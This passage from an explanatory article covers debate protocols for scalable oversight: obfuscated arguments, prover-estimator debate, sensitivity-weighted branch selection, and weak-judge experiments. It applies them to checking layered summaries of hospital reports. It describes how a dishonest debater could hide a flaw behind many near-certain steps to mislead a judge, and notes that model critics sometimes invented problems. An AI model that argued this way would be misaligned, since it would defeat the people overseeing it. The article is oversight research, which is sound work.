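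- Accumulated impressions. "Morale on the wards was poor" might rest on 30 reports, each with a remark that the summaries slightly overstate. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is exaggerated and still be unable to name a report that refutes it.

The last case is closest to an obfuscated argument. In part of an honest argument that Barnes and Christiano published, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A judge can hardly tell those apart on one step. But if a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 29%.

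### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, called the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The opponent, called the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A human judges the last one.

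Suppose a false claim rests on four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 75% is too low, she gains 25 points when the sub-claim is true and loses 75 when it is false. She is right three times in four, so she gains nothing on average. An honest prover who knows that all four are true gains 25 points every time. Obfuscation therefore doesn't help the prover, because she has to know something the estimator doesn't in order to gain points on average.

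In the full protocol, the prover can also earn points before the last round by predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous one. The rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator in a later round outweighs any earlier losses.

The protocol requires the claim to be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't easily overturn it. Formally, a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim's own answer flips with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 48 of the 64 reports say that nobody was harmed, and the conclusion is that most incidents harmed nobody. At least 16 of the 48 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. That makes ρ = 48/16 = 3, so a 5% chance of error in each report gives at most a 15% chance of a false conclusion. The claim "No report describes a death" is far less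 stable, with a ρ of 64, because an error in any one of the 64 reports overturns it.

The paper proves two guarantees. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if she has a stable way to split the claim into sub-claims she can answer. Second, for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that uses only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average reward low unless her answers are usually right. The second guarantee doesn't require stability. A true claim with only fragile support will therefore lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail.

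"Moderately more" depends heavily on the number of sub-claims. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 4,096 with a fan-in of 4 and about a billion with a fan-in of 10. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It describes what training would reward, so a manager can't use it to check whether conclusion A is right. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

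### Choosing branches by how much depends on them

A later protocol is simpler and works for individual claims. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have the two sides proceed as follows:

1. The defender splits the claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. These answers must imply the claim.
2. The opponent calculates how easily mistakes in the answers could overturn the claim. If the result, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once.
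3. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those on which the claim depends most, and the process repeats with that sub-claim.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that is left.

To calculate ρ, the opponent gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of mistakes that could overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. It is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. The opponent then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the claim is false, the defender's wrong answers form one of those sets, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the person is looking at a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

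Checking every final sub-claim would take qᵈ judgements, whereas this protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ debates. In the paper's example, a claim depends on the majority of 99 published studies, and two thirds of them are said to support it, which makes ρ about 4. If each study's support were itself a majority verdict on 99 items, checking everything would take 9,801 judgements, but 47 debates would catch a false claim with 95% probability.

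The savings depend entirely on redundancy, as the hospital's fan-in of 4 shows. The table gives the chance that one debate exposes a false conclusion, assuming the defender calls all four inputs to every merge true.

| Inputs that must be true at each merge | ρ | Three levels, 64 reports | Eight levels, 65,536 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 1.6% | 0.0015% |
| Any three | 2 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
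| Any two | 1.33 | 42% | 10% |
| Any one | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The top row again gives the 1/64 of a random path. When every input matters, ρ equals q and the protocol saves nothing. Many summary sentences are like this, because a sentence that combines three facts is wrong if any of them is wrong. The opponent could tell which case applies from the provenance records described earlier. For example, conclusion C rests on either report 7 alone or reports 23 and 24 together. If the defender says that all three hold, ρ is 1 because the opponent always picks report 7, since C can't be false if report 7 supports it. If C needed all three reports, ρ would be 3.

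Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs at least about ρᵈ judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. The bound counts the opponent's consultations as well as the judge's. Somebody or something therefore has to do the testing, but it can be the opponent, using a model that imitates the judge to test all 84 links.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives each side a strategy that is best whatever the other does, and it works on every question rather than only on average. The paper contains no experiments.

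### Experiments with weaker judges

The most relevant recent test is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026). A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued its case without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all of which have answers that code can check.

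The scores are macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 on correct answers and on incorrect ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
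| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Chance could explain the last two changes but not the first three. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected barely rose.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancy but only 16% to 31% of those from debate. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The team tested only five pairs of models, so they treat their explanation of when debate helps as a well-supported hypothesis. It still gives builders a reason to require the judge to quote the source passage in its verdict.

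The critic's opening statement produced all of the gain, and further rounds of argument between the two sides made no measurable difference. If that holds for summaries, the hospital could ask the opposing model once for its best objection, give the manager the link, and skip the debate.

The same paper reviews earlier experiments, some of which used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and hid the passage from the judge. Debate could then beat consultancy, because the debaters brought out evidence that the judge lacked. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. A traced summary already gives the reader the passage, so an opponent may add less there than it did when the passage was hidden. Tests with weak judges in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains.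 In other work, criticism written by models helped people find flaws in summaries, although the critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

None of the experiments cited here tested debate over multi-level summaries. A builder could run a small test by planting known errors, including drift and omissions, at each level of an invented tree of summaries and giving auditors ten minutes per conclusion. One group would choose its own paths, another would get paths chosen at random, and a third would get an opponent's single best objection. Half of the conclusions should be sound, to show how often the opponent persuades auditors to reject a true one.
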